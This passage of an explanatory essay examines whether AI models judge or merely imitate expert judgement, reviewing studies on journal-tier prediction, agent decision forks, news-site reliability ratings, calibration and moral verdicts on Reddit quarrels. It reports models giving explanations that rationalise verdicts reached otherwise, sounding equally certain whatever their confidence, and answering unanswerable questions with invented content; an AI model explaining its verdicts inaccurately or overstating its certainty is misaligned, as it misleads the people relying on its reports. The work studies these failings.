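| Guessing | 25.0 |
| 11 leading models of March 2026, average | 31.1 |
| Junior researchers, average | 31.7 |
| Editors and board members, average | 36.2 |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8 |
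| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6 |
| Best model trained on journal decisions | 59.2 |

The majority votes leave out ties, and the editors tied on 31 of the 120 pitches. In psychology, the best trained model reached 85.5 per cent, though there were no human judges to compare it with.

Gong and colleagues think that individual reviewers are noisy but that a field's many decisions together contain a signal. The editors did disagree a great deal, scoring 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But it doesn't follow that the model judges ideas better than they do, because the correct answer was the tier of the journal that published the study, and the journals had seen the methods and results. An editor who rightly admired an idea would have been marked wrong if poor data later put the study in a lower-tier journal.

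The models may also have learned to judge pitches partly by their style. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches and removed much of the theoretical framing, one trained model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent. The larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 per cent, so its judgements depended less on the framing.

Unlike the fact that a television lacks 8K, a decision to publish is also itself a value judgement, made by editors and reviewers. A model trained on such decisions therefore learns what they valued, which Kim and his co-authors would call mimetic. Gong and colleagues partly accept this. They describe journal tiers as a proxy for a field's evaluation rather than a measure of merit, and warn that models may inherit a bias towards safe, incremental work.

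### Decision forks

Two papers from the same field and year still differ in almost everything, including how well the authors carried out the idea and how lucky they were. To find out whether one judgement was better than another, we would ideally change only the judgement. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

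When an agent attempts the same task many times, two attempts sometimes reach the same situation and then diverge, at a point that Pan and colleagues call a decision fork. In one example, an agent had to repair a damaged language model. A fault in the table that turns words into numbers had raised the model's error score from about 2.55 to 10.5. One attempt retrained only the table, while the other multiplied the whole table by various factors to see which worked best. The first reduced the error to 7.38 and the second only to 10.15, so retraining is the correct answer. The model being tested is given the task, the history up to the fork and the two options, but nothing that happened afterwards.

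In their notation, *h* is the shared history, *c<sub>i</sub>* is an option and *U* scores the result. A good judge picks the option with the higher expected score, $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h, c_i]$. Nobody can observe that expectation, so the label comes from *E<sub>i</sub>*, the evidence that each branch actually produced:

$$y = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,2\}} U(E_i)$$

Comparing the two options at a fork separates the judgement from its circumstances in a way that citations cannot. The circumstances are the same for both options, and usually the same model made both attempts, so chance determined which attempt took which option. The agent's reputation cannot affect the result either, because the tests don't depend on who wrote the code.

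The separation is imperfect because later work on a branch can succeed or fail for unrelated reasons. Only 172 of the 502 questions compare two separate attempts. The other 330 come from single attempts in which the agent tried one approach, failed, and then succeeded with another. The second approach may have worked partly because of what the agent learned from the first.

A good decision can also end badly. In another task, an agent had to fool an image classifier by changing as few pixels as possible. One method had worked on 80 per cent of a sample and another on 43 per cent, so the first was the sensible choice. It then ran out of time on the full set of images, although the task had mentioned no time limit. The outcome favoured the method with less evidence behind it. Pan and colleagues keep a question only if four other models, shown the full record, all agree with its label, so they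 removed this one. Running each branch many times would reduce the influence of luck more directly.

A model had to choose correctly in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7 per cent. The models averaged 62.3 per cent when a decisive fact was already in the history, but 21.0 per cent when only a completed check or more substantial later work could justify the answer. More reasoning time made almost no difference to the two models that Pan and colleagues tested for this.

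Training did help in a study by Pan and colleagues, who gave a model the correct answers, had it write out its reasoning, and trained a copy that had not seen the answers to reproduce that reasoning. On software tasks it had not been trained on, the copy scored 47.9 per cent, up from 30.0. Its advice also raised another agent's success rate on 41 tasks from 14.6 to 33.7 per cent, while perfectly correct advice would have raised it to 39.0. However, the researchers had used earlier attempts at those same tasks to find the decisions worth thinking about. On a new task, an agent would also have to notice when it had reached one.

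### Choosing the outcome

The outcomes in all these studies are facts, but somebody had to choose them as measures of merit. Set out as an argument, a verdict from the citation-trained judge looks like this:

1. Paper A will receive more citations than paper B.
2. Of two papers from the same field and year, the one that receives more citations is better.
3. So paper A is better.

Training can make the judge more reliable about line 1. Line 2 is a bridge premise, and more citation data cannot support it, because the data record only who cited what. Tong and colleagues defend line 2 by citing an essay in which Hume, who is known for the is-ought gap, argued that the joint verdict of qualified judges can set a standard of taste. This is a philosophical argument, and citations fit it only loosely, since researchers also cite papers to refute them.

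*ReviewGuard* (2026), which describes a system that scores papers for journal editors, defends the use of citations on more practical grounds. It acknowledges that training a system to predict citations and then testing it on citations is circular, and that the system's scores do not measure rigour or novelty. But it argues that citations are the only objective signal available on a large scale, and that developers could replace them with a better measure without changing the rest of the system. That is a good reason to use citations for now, but it also implies that the method does not determine what to measure.

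A narrower measure is less affected by fame and fashion. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) labels ideas by their results on public leaderboards, where methods compete on the same task. But a leaderboard shows only which method scored higher, and researchers may still disagree about whether the task was worth working on. Pan and colleagues' measure has a similar gap. They point out that a clean program and a hasty one can pass the same tests, and that the clean one's advantage appears only when somebody has to change it. A record that ends with the tests would therefore rate the two programs as equally good.

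Even the shopping experiments use weights that somebody chose. Liang and colleagues score a purchase that meets the requirement by dividing the lowest price of a suitable product by the price paid. In one test, the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the more expensive one scores 0.77 instead of 1. Overpaying by $422 lowers the score by 0.23, while buying a television without 8K lowers it by 2, however much money it saves. A customer who was short of money might weigh these mistakes very differently.

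The objection is much less damaging in the shopping case because customers normally set their own requirements. If a woman asks for 8K and gets something else, she has failed by her own standard. Anderson's view that people have special authority about how their own lives are going supports using that standard. No single person has this authority over what makes a paper good. A developer who chooses citations as the measure is deciding for everyone with a stake in the research, and should be ready to defend that decision.

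### What outcomes can still correct

Once people have agreed on a measure, outcomes can reveal a judge's errors that would be hard to find by reading its explanations. Six of the 11 leading models that Gong and colleagues tested never put a single management pitch in the lowest tier, although a quarter of them belonged there. The researchers could detect this leniency because they knew where the papers had appeared.

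Outcomes can also correct overconfidence. The models trained on journal decisions tended to be more confident when they were right. They were right in 94.6 per cent of the tenth of cases where they were most confident, on average across the eight fields. The editors were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Gong and colleagues propose that journals use such a model to decide which submissions need the most attention from human reviewers. A journal could do this even if it thought the tiers a poor guide to merit in difficult cases.

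Researchers can also check one measure against another. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six language models with what human researchers went on to do. The models' match with the ideas that people pursued was only 18 per cent of the level that human communities reached. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, those that matched no human paper did worst. The low match therefore probably reflects weaker ideas rather than good directions that everyone else had missed, unless the experts have the same blind spots as the rest of their field.

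### Where no agreed outcome exists

The consequences of some judgements arrive too late to serve as evidence. Whether a proposal for AI safety research was a good one may depend on dangers from systems that nobody has built yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore used experts' preferences as the standard. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark kept only judgements they reported strong confidence in, which left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77 per cent. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. The discussion probably made the preferences better informed, but they are still opinions about what will matter. Dropping the less confident judgements also removes many of the cases where people most need help.

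In other cases, data is plentiful but people reject it as a measure. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rejects clicks and shares as evidence of good design because outrage also attracts them. It relies instead on three experts' judgements of posters, book covers and similar work. Its pilot shows that expert labels need checking too. The experts' preferred item appeared first in 95.6 per cent of pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would have scored very well without assessing the designs.

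School phone bans present a different difficulty. Researchers can measure the results, but a school cannot run the same year twice, with and without the ban, as an agent can repeat a task. Comparing similar schools is the nearest substitute. Someone must then decide how much each year counts. In Liang and colleagues' definition of utility, a factor *γ* between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of each later step. Take the phone pouches' effects on well-being, −0.2 in the first year and +0.16 by the second, and suppose that the gain lasts into a third year for a pupil who stays throughout. The total is

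$$-0.2 + 0.16\gamma + 0.16\gamma^2$$

The same three years of results total about +0.07 with *γ* at 0.9, which makes the ban look good for the pupil, but about −0.05 with *γ* at 0.6, which makes it look bad.

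## The view that language models only imitate judgement

Gong and colleagues' best model predicted journal tiers more accurately than experienced editors, even without access to the methods or results that the journals had considered. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, and his co-authors think language models do something similar whenever people ask them for a judgement. On this view, a model can match experts' verdicts without doing the checking that gives those verdicts their authority.

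Suppose a woman has memorised a health inspector's list of clean restaurants. If we ask her only about restaurants on the list, we can't tell her answers from the inspector's. We can trust his answers because he has looked in the fridges, but we can trust hers only if the kitchens haven't changed since his last visit. If a restaurant changes owners, he can inspect it again, while she will repeat the old verdict.

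Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a similar point in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue against *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), which concludes from models' behaviour that it does. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons then sorted photographs they had never seen. We needn't conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Very different processes can produce the same behaviour, so a model's agreement with experts doesn't show that it judges as they do.

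*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces checking. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) attribute this illusion to how the systems work, and say that it persists even when the answers are accurate. But in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi calls it a flaw in people's interpretation of the models. Both descriptions could be correct, but they need different evidence. Experiments on readers can show whether fluent answers mislead them, but finding out whether anything in a model checks its answers requires experiments on models.

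### The seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe text generation as a walk through a network of words. Given the text so far, *c<sub>t</sub>*, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one:

$$w_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

The model adds the token to the text and repeats the process. The formula ranks continuations by how likely they are, not by whether they are true. Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgement into seven stages, match each with a stage of machine processing, and find what they call a fault line at every one.

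The first is grounding. Human judgement starts from what people see and hear, including faces and tones of voice, whereas a language model starts from text. Given only a transcript, it might treat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark, although anyone in the room would have heard a threat. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that models which accept images and sound still lack real perception, because they don't explore the world for themselves. Models do lose evidence this way, but people often have to judge without it too. An appeal judge who reads the sentence in a transcript can't hear the tone, but she may still recognise the threat because she has met threats before. Much of the argument therefore depends on experience.

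People interpret new situations using remembered events, an early sense of how objects and other minds behave, and concepts they have built up through practice. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that models have only statistical associations between words. In Scientific American, Quattrociocchi asks readers to imagine a doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis typically sounds. Most patients would be alarmed. But millions of reports also contain a great deal of evidence about illness, and Anderson's argument that first-hand feeling is evidence doesn't make other people's accounts worthless. Training on text can teach a model both what happened to patients and how doctors talk, and a patient would want to know which of the two a diagnosis came from.

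The last fault line between human and model judgement is value. A person's judgement expresses what she cares about, and she may lose money, a friend or her reputation if she is wrong, whereas a model loses nothing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite research in which models trained with human feedback said that a woman should not be harassed to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but accepted that she might be tortured to prevent one. Anyone who cared about the woman would see that torture is worse, so the models were probably responding to the word "harassed". Having something at stake makes a person answerable for her verdict, but it doesn't always improve the verdict. Courts, for example, exclude judges who stand to gain from a case.

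The other four fault lines concern the steps in between:

- **Parsing.** People see a scene with objects and intentions in it, while a model's software cuts text into tokens and may split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist". This example is weak, because the network can combine the pieces again before it answers.
- **Motivation.** People reason towards goals, while the model's computation has no goals of its own.
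- **Causality.** People ask what would have happened otherwise, while models rely on correlations and do worse on unfamiliar hypothetical cases.
- **Metacognition.** People can notice that they don't know and withhold judgement. A model must always produce something, and its "I'm not sure" is just another likely phrase.

### Six models and 2,286 news sites

Loru and colleagues' study of news sites is the main experiment behind this view. It uses ratings from NewsGuard, an organisation that assesses sites for factual accuracy, editorial standards and transparency. The researchers gave six models the text of each site's homepage and asked them to judge whether the site was reliable, give it a political label and list keywords explaining the verdict. The prompt neither defined "reliable" nor gave examples. The models were Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral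 Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. All six classified 2,286 English-language sites, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sites, but a model that called every site unreliable would score 100 per cent on this measure. GPT-4o mini wrongly called 32 per cent of the reliable sites unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent, while the other four models made substantially fewer such mistakes. The researchers also had ratings for 916 of the sites from a second organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check. The models were often more than 90 per cent accurate at the top and bottom of its scale, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the sites in the middle unreliable.

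To see whether a site's political leaning affected the models' errors, Loru and colleagues drew 40 sites at random from each combination of leaning and reliability, repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. Among the sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. The models also tended to overrate centrist and left-leaning sites. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in training text, so a model can confuse legitimate conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that use similar words. They don't take the pattern as a sign of partisan preferences.

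These errors are better evidence of imitation than the agreement is, because a judge who checked the conservative newspapers' stories should have found them sound. But a model that checked what it could and also used political leaning as weak evidence could make the same errors, so they don't show that it checked nothing.

Loru and colleagues also rely on the keywords. For sites they called reliable, the models listed terms to do with neutrality, transparency and facts. For the others they listed "misinformation" and "conspiracy", and they picked out words such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state" from the homepages. The researchers infer that the ratings may rest on associations with words like these. However, a keyword that accompanies a rating need not have caused it, and DeepSeek-V3 could fluently explain a choice it had never made. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) recommends that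 models distinguish their stated reasons from a verified account of the computation behind a rating, and researchers who study models should do the same. To learn whether "deep state" influenced a rating, they would have to delete it from the homepage and ask the model again.

### Judging a site by its name

In a more revealing test, the models received only a site's web address. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision, the share of sites a model puts in a category that belong there, with recall, the share of sites belonging there that it finds:

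$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with the address alone. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. For comparison, a judge that called all 2,286 sites reliable would score 0.68 with "reliable" as the category.

A model that answers from a site's name has not examined the site. It may have learned from its training text what other people say about the site, possibly including the experts' own ratings, much as the woman learned the inspector's list. The models also had little chance to do better with the homepage, because it may not show some of what NewsGuard assesses, such as who owns a site and how it corrects errors.

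Reputation can be good evidence. Suppose a site has published invented stories for years, and a reader puts the chance that it is now reliable at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. Its homepage looks respectable. If that is twice as common among reliable sites as among unreliable ones, the odds rise to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. She should still call the site unreliable, as she would have from its name alone. She then learns that a new owner has replaced the staff and corrected the old stories, which she considers fifty times as likely if the site is now reliable as if it is not. The odds rise to 100 to 9, or about 92 per cent, and she should change her verdict.

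So a homepage adding little to a name isn't necessarily a fault. Reputation replaces judgement only if news of the new owner would also make no difference, and the name-only test can't show whether it would.

### Fifty people and the same procedure

Loru and colleagues then gave people and a model the same procedure. On the machine side, they used a group of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The steps were:

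1. Choose five of six criteria for judging a news site and rank them.
2. Look at the site's homepage and up to two articles.
3. Score the site from 1 to 5 on each chosen criterion.
4. Decide whether the site is reliable.

Fifty Italian-speaking adults with no training in assessing credibility each evaluated six Italian news sites. Together they covered 37 sites, but the comparison includes only 27 because some sites blocked the agents.

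Both people and agents put factual accuracy first. The agents consistently ranked ownership transparency among their top three criteria, while people rarely chose it and often put it last. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. The other two criteria were whether a site names its authors and whether it offers diverse perspectives.

The results don't fit a simple contrast between people who judge and models that imitate. The participants were about equally likely to call a site reliable whether or not NewsGuard did. The agents identified every unreliable site, but partly because they were so strict. They rejected 77 per cent of the sites that people had called reliable, and were also poor at recognising the sites that NewsGuard considered reliable.

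The agents' interest in ownership was also closer to professional practice. Fact-checkers often leave a site to find out who is behind it and what others say about it, which researchers call lateral reading. Loru and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and suggest the agents' priorities may come from fact-checking material in their training data. That is plausible, since the agents chose their criteria before they read a site's content. But trainee fact-checkers also get their criteria from a manual. It matters more whether the agents then found out who owned each site, which a ranking of criteria can't show.

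Loru and colleagues interpret even the shared first choice differently for people and agents. They suggest that people who ranked factual accuracy first were probably reasoning about content, whereas the agents were following learned associations between words. Other research may support this contrast, but the rankings can't, because both groups ranked factual accuracy first.

Later accounts describe a sharper contrast between people and models than the published results show. In Scientific American, Quattrociocchi writes that people considered external facts, prior events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. But in the matched procedure, people gave more weight to language and style than the models did, as Sapienza University of Rome's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* also reports. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus add that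 human evaluators often withheld firm judgements when the evidence was incomplete. The main text of Loru and colleagues' article doesn't report this result, and evaluators were asked for a yes or a no.

The participants might have done better with more time, since a whole session lasted 15 to 20 minutes, or about three minutes per site at most. It is also fair to say that they were still judging, even if badly, just as a weak chess player still plays chess. But judging in this sense doesn't guarantee a verdict worth having.

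The models are also old. The newest, Llama 4 Maverick, came out in April 2025. The study doesn't show how often a current model that searches the web before answering would look up a site's owner or check its stories.

### Comparing like with like

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about fluent answers but reject the comparison behind it. They point out that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a model that lacks the documents, search tools and reviewers that surround it in use. Cabitza and Colombo argue that this choice creates much of the contrast. Individual people often mistake correlations for causes, express too much confidence and fail to suspend judgement. Practices such as keeping records, repeating experiments and inviting criticism are often what make them reliable. The 50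 participants, who had few of these aids, illustrate the point well.

Cabitza and Colombo also object to describing a language model's output as a walk through words. They argue that explaining next-token prediction doesn't settle what a model's text is worth, just as explaining how ink reaches paper doesn't settle whether the legal argument written there is sound. They add that the probabilities depend on representations the model builds up over many layers, not on fixed links between words. The formula for the next token doesn't specify how a model computes these probabilities. For example, adding up the figures would help a model predict the conclusion of an auditor's report.

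They would rather assess the whole practice, from the prompt to the consequences. In their example, one clinician consults a general-purpose model alone. Another uses the same model in a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, shows where sources conflict, and requires her to verify and sign each claim before it enters a patient's record. The second clinician's claims have much better support. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call such additions partial remedies and warn that these can make answers more persuasive while leaving it unclear who is responsible.

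The second clinician's advantage depends on whether she checks before she signs. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, give some reason to worry that she may not. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked difficult questions that they could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. Access to that advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, whether they had asked for the advice or simply saw it on the screen. This is strong evidence that epistemia happens to readers, but it doesn't show how a model produces its advice. The participants also weren't clinicians with a guideline in front of them and a duty to sign.

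### A difference in calibration?

Another reply is that the supposed fault lines are differences in calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. People and machines both have to act on uncertain evidence, so both need to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, hedge, look further or decline. People learn to do this partly by living with the consequences, while models learn it from statistical patterns. If a model's confidence is well calibrated and it declines whenever that confidence is too low, it does what Quattrociocchi and colleagues say its design rules out. A model must always produce text, but it can decline by writing "I can't tell from this", so what matters is whether it does so at the right times.

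The evidence for this view is mixed. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, on real and invented history. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was about 2.5 times as high for the invented history. This suggests that the model distinguished the two internally, although unfamiliar names may explain part of the difference. But it did not express significantly more uncertainty when questions went beyond its training data.

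Newer models also often fail to decline questions they cannot answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026) asked six of them questions whose answers were not in the accompanying videos. When the models answered anyway, 87 to 99 per cent of their answers described things not in the video. Reasoning before answering made Gemini 2.5 Flash decline such questions more often, by 4 to 13 percentage points, but made a Qwen model decline less often under standard prompting. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they solved a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became substantially less well calibrated on logic problems after working through them.

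These results count against the claim that models have no internal signal of uncertainty, but they also suggest that many models use that signal poorly. More capable models may not do better. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), which treats a wide range of faults as miscalibration, argues that gains in capability don't reliably reduce miscalibration and can hide it.

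Better calibration would not settle the matter either. The usual measure sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. In the news study, a judge that called every site reliable with 52 per cent confidence would have an error of almost zero, because 52 per cent of the sites were reliable. It would be almost perfectly calibrated but unable to tell reliable sites from unreliable ones. *The Polite Liar* (2025) adds that a model's confidence may sit in a probability distribution that the user never sees, while its wording sounds equally certain about everything. A judge could also predict NewsGuard's verdicts with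 perfectly calibrated confidence without checking a single story.

### What would separate imitation from judgement

The most useful cases are those in which reputation and evidence disagree. Take a disreputable site that has reformed and a respected one whose new owner has started to invent stories. Both changes should happen after the model's training ends, so that it can't have read about them. Researchers could then give the model each site's articles, corrections and ownership records, and also present each set of records under the other site's name. With the name held fixed, the effect of the evidence is

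$$\Pr(\text{reliable} \mid \text{name, good record}) - \Pr(\text{reliable} \mid \text{name, bad record})$$

A judge that repeats reputations would score about 0, and one that follows clear evidence would score close to 1. A model might also score well by judging tone, because honest sites tend to sound calmer. Some of the invented stories should therefore be written in sober prose and some of the accurate ones in shrill prose.

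Letting the model find the records itself would be even more informative. Researchers could see whether it opens a document that a story cites, detects that the document doesn't support the story, and, if the records are missing, reports that it can't tell whether the story is true.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues propose tests of this general kind, which would check whether a system asks for missing information, whether its conclusions follow real changes instead of surface associations, whether it still performs well when familiar correlations no longer hold, and whether it abstains when it should. If current models failed such tests, the case that they only imitate judgement would be much stronger than the news study makes it.

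If a model passed all these tests, it would be wrong to say that it matched experts' verdicts without checking anything. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could still say that epistemia persists, because they think it follows from the architecture even when a system's answers are accurate and calibrated. But then no test of a model's behaviour could count against their view. The remaining disagreement would be about whether judgement requires beliefs and something to lose. That matters for deciding who should be held responsible for a bad verdict, but a model's verdict could depend on the facts either way.

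## Whether verdicts follow the facts or the wording

In a *Nature* article of February 2026, Haas and colleagues argue that good moral performance doesn't prove moral competence, which also requires the right reasons. A model that has read thousands of moral dilemmas could perform well by recalling the usual answers. It might then fail on an unfamiliar case, which would matter a great deal if a hospital used it to help allocate organ transplants. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, reports their view that proof of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably on a large scale.

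Haas and colleagues want researchers to write new cases, because models have already read the existing tests and the commentary on them. Researchers should then vary both details that matter and details that don't. Deceiving your spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. They should also vary the format, since models have given opposite answers to the same question when asked for a brief reply instead of a choice from a list. Most evaluations do less. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements.

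### Three tests

A model that bases its verdicts on evidence should change a verdict when a decisive fact changes and keep it when only the presentation changes. We can also test the model by changing the criterion. Suppose it has judged a school's phone ban by its effect on pupils' well-being, and we now ask it to judge the ban by test scores. It should apply the new criterion to the same facts, or openly decline if it considers the criterion bad.

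Researchers usually report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes. A high flip rate is good when a decisive fact has changed but bad when only the wording has. Either way, researchers need to compare it with the flip rate across repeated runs of an identical prompt, because models choose their words partly at random. If a model blames a man for a quarrel in 90 per cent of runs and clears him in the rest, two runs will disagree 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

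### Changing the presentation

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva collected 2,939 of these posts from early 2025 and had a language model rewrite each one in up to 11 ways. Four other models then blamed the writer, the other person, both or neither, or said they needed more information. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model's verdict changed.

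| Model | Any of three reruns differs | Small edits | New viewpoint | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30 | 21 |

The small edits removed a sentence of background, changed a trivial detail or added a remark about something like the weather. They flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts on average, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard as largely within the models' own noise. That comparison makes the noise look slightly too large, because a post counts as noisy if any of three reruns differed, while each edited post had only one chance to differ from the usual verdict. So small edits may have a slight effect of their own, most clearly on GPT-4.1.

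Changes of viewpoint had a much larger effect, flipping 24.3 per cent of verdicts. These versions told the story either in the first person without the forum's slang or in the third person about "the main person". Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts of all kinds and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict. But the new viewpoints also came with new answer labels, such as "at fault" in place of the forum's "You're the Asshole", and someone may be at fault without being an asshole. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes how very subtle changes to the labels in Moral Machine dilemmas altered the values models appeared to hold, though some of its models were as old as LLaMA 2. So we can't tell how much of the 24.3 per cent comes from the viewpoint itself.

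The researchers tested the question formats on 1,200 original and rewritten posts. The verdict stayed the same across three formats in only 35.7 per cent of cases, but this figure appears to include a format in which the model received only the post, with no request for a verdict. Another model then inferred a verdict from its advice, and agreed with one human rater on only 48 per cent of a test sample and with the other on 56 per cent. When all three formats asked for a verdict, each model kept the same one in 59 to 68 per cent of cases. These formats asked for the verdict first, asked for the explanation first, or put the instructions in the system prompt, text that a company supplies before the user's message.

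A third or more of the verdicts therefore depended on the format, which is a serious failure of the wording test. The share is probably lower for ordinary posts, because the sample gave equal weight to four kinds of verdict, whereas the models usually blamed only the other person, and those verdicts were the most stable. Verdicts that blamed both people or neither changed much more often. Some of these cases must be close calls, where a model leans 52 to 48 one way and a tiny change can flip its verdict. But the flips weren't all minor, since 58 per cent of those that followed a rewritten post changed whether the model blamed the writer.

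The format also affects how often the models blame the writer. On unaltered posts from the balanced sample, they blamed only the writer 38.2 per cent of the time when asked for a verdict first, and 9.2 per cent of the time when given the post alone. The true difference is probably smaller, because the model that inferred the verdicts too often concluded that a response didn't contain one. Still, someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel is more likely to get sympathy and practical advice than someone who asks whether she was wrong.

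### Whether explanations drive verdicts

One man wrote that he had questioned his girlfriend's wish for a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine often gave her debilitating anxiety. Three of the four models gave the verdict that nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models now gave the verdict that he was at fault. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response described him as "paternalistic", and Qwen2.5's described him as "judgmental and unsupportive".

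His new confidence might be weak evidence of how he treats her. But the criticism in the explanations was that he had tried to influence her decision, which he also did in the original version. A reader who saw only the second explanation would think his interference was the reason for the verdict.

In this format, the models wrote their verdicts before their explanations. A model produces text in order, so the written explanation could not have influenced the verdict. It might still describe what did influence the verdict, but we would need other evidence to know whether it does.

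Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that explanations are rationalisations that depend on the verdict. Part of their evidence is a measure of how confident the wording is:

$$\text{net stance} = \frac{\text{confident words} - \text{hedges}}{\text{total words}} \times 100$$

Third-person narration raised the score by 0.082, which is about one more confident word (such as "clearly"), or one fewer hedge (such as "perhaps"), in every 1,200 words. Few readers would notice, and a change in tone is weak evidence of what caused the verdict. The tea case is better evidence because the stated reasons were available all along.

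Asking for the explanation first changed verdicts, with more of them spreading the blame or finding nobody at fault. This suggests that writing out reasons can affect a verdict, although the new order of the instructions might have caused the change instead. To separate these two explanations, researchers could remove a decisive reason from a half-finished answer and see what verdict the model then reaches.

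Long reasoning before the answer made little difference to stability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats in 69.2 per cent of cases with extended reasoning and 67.8 per cent without it. The rate was 61.3 per cent for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and 58.6 per cent for V3. The gap was much larger between OpenAI's o3-mini, at 78.4 per cent, and GPT-4.1, at 58.9 per cent, but these two models also differ in ways other than their reasoning.

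The models' reasoning may partly explain this. Another model classified nearly 10,000 records of it. In 58.3 per cent, the model being tested had taken a side within the first third of its analysis. Only 28.4 per cent contained a serious attempt to test the conclusion, such as making the best case for the person the model went on to blame. The figure was 50.0 per cent for Claude and 14.0 per cent for QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model that often wrote "but wait" without reconsidering very much. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of records that contained any checking at all, 45.8 per cent in the main text and 85.6 per cent in an appendix.

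Models' verdicts also varied more across formats in cases where the models checked their reasoning. Verdicts matched across formats in 37.9 per cent of cases where models checked their reasoning in every format, and in 76.2 per cent of cases where they checked it in none. Hard cases probably cause both the checking and the inconsistency, so this result is not a reason to discourage models from checking.

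### Relevant features among irrelevant details

A model can base its verdict on the relevant facts only if it recognises which ones they are. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) gave 12 moral cases from earlier research to six models from 2024 and early 2025 and to a group of people without philosophical training. Both groups had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information might help. Then 590 other people compared pairs of responses without knowing which came from a model.

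The models did as well as people or better on all five tasks. GPT-4o had the largest lead at identifying relevant features, with a Bradley-Terry score 0.33 above the human one, which implies that judges would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time. The researchers used the best of four to six human responses to each case, so the typical person would presumably have done worse.

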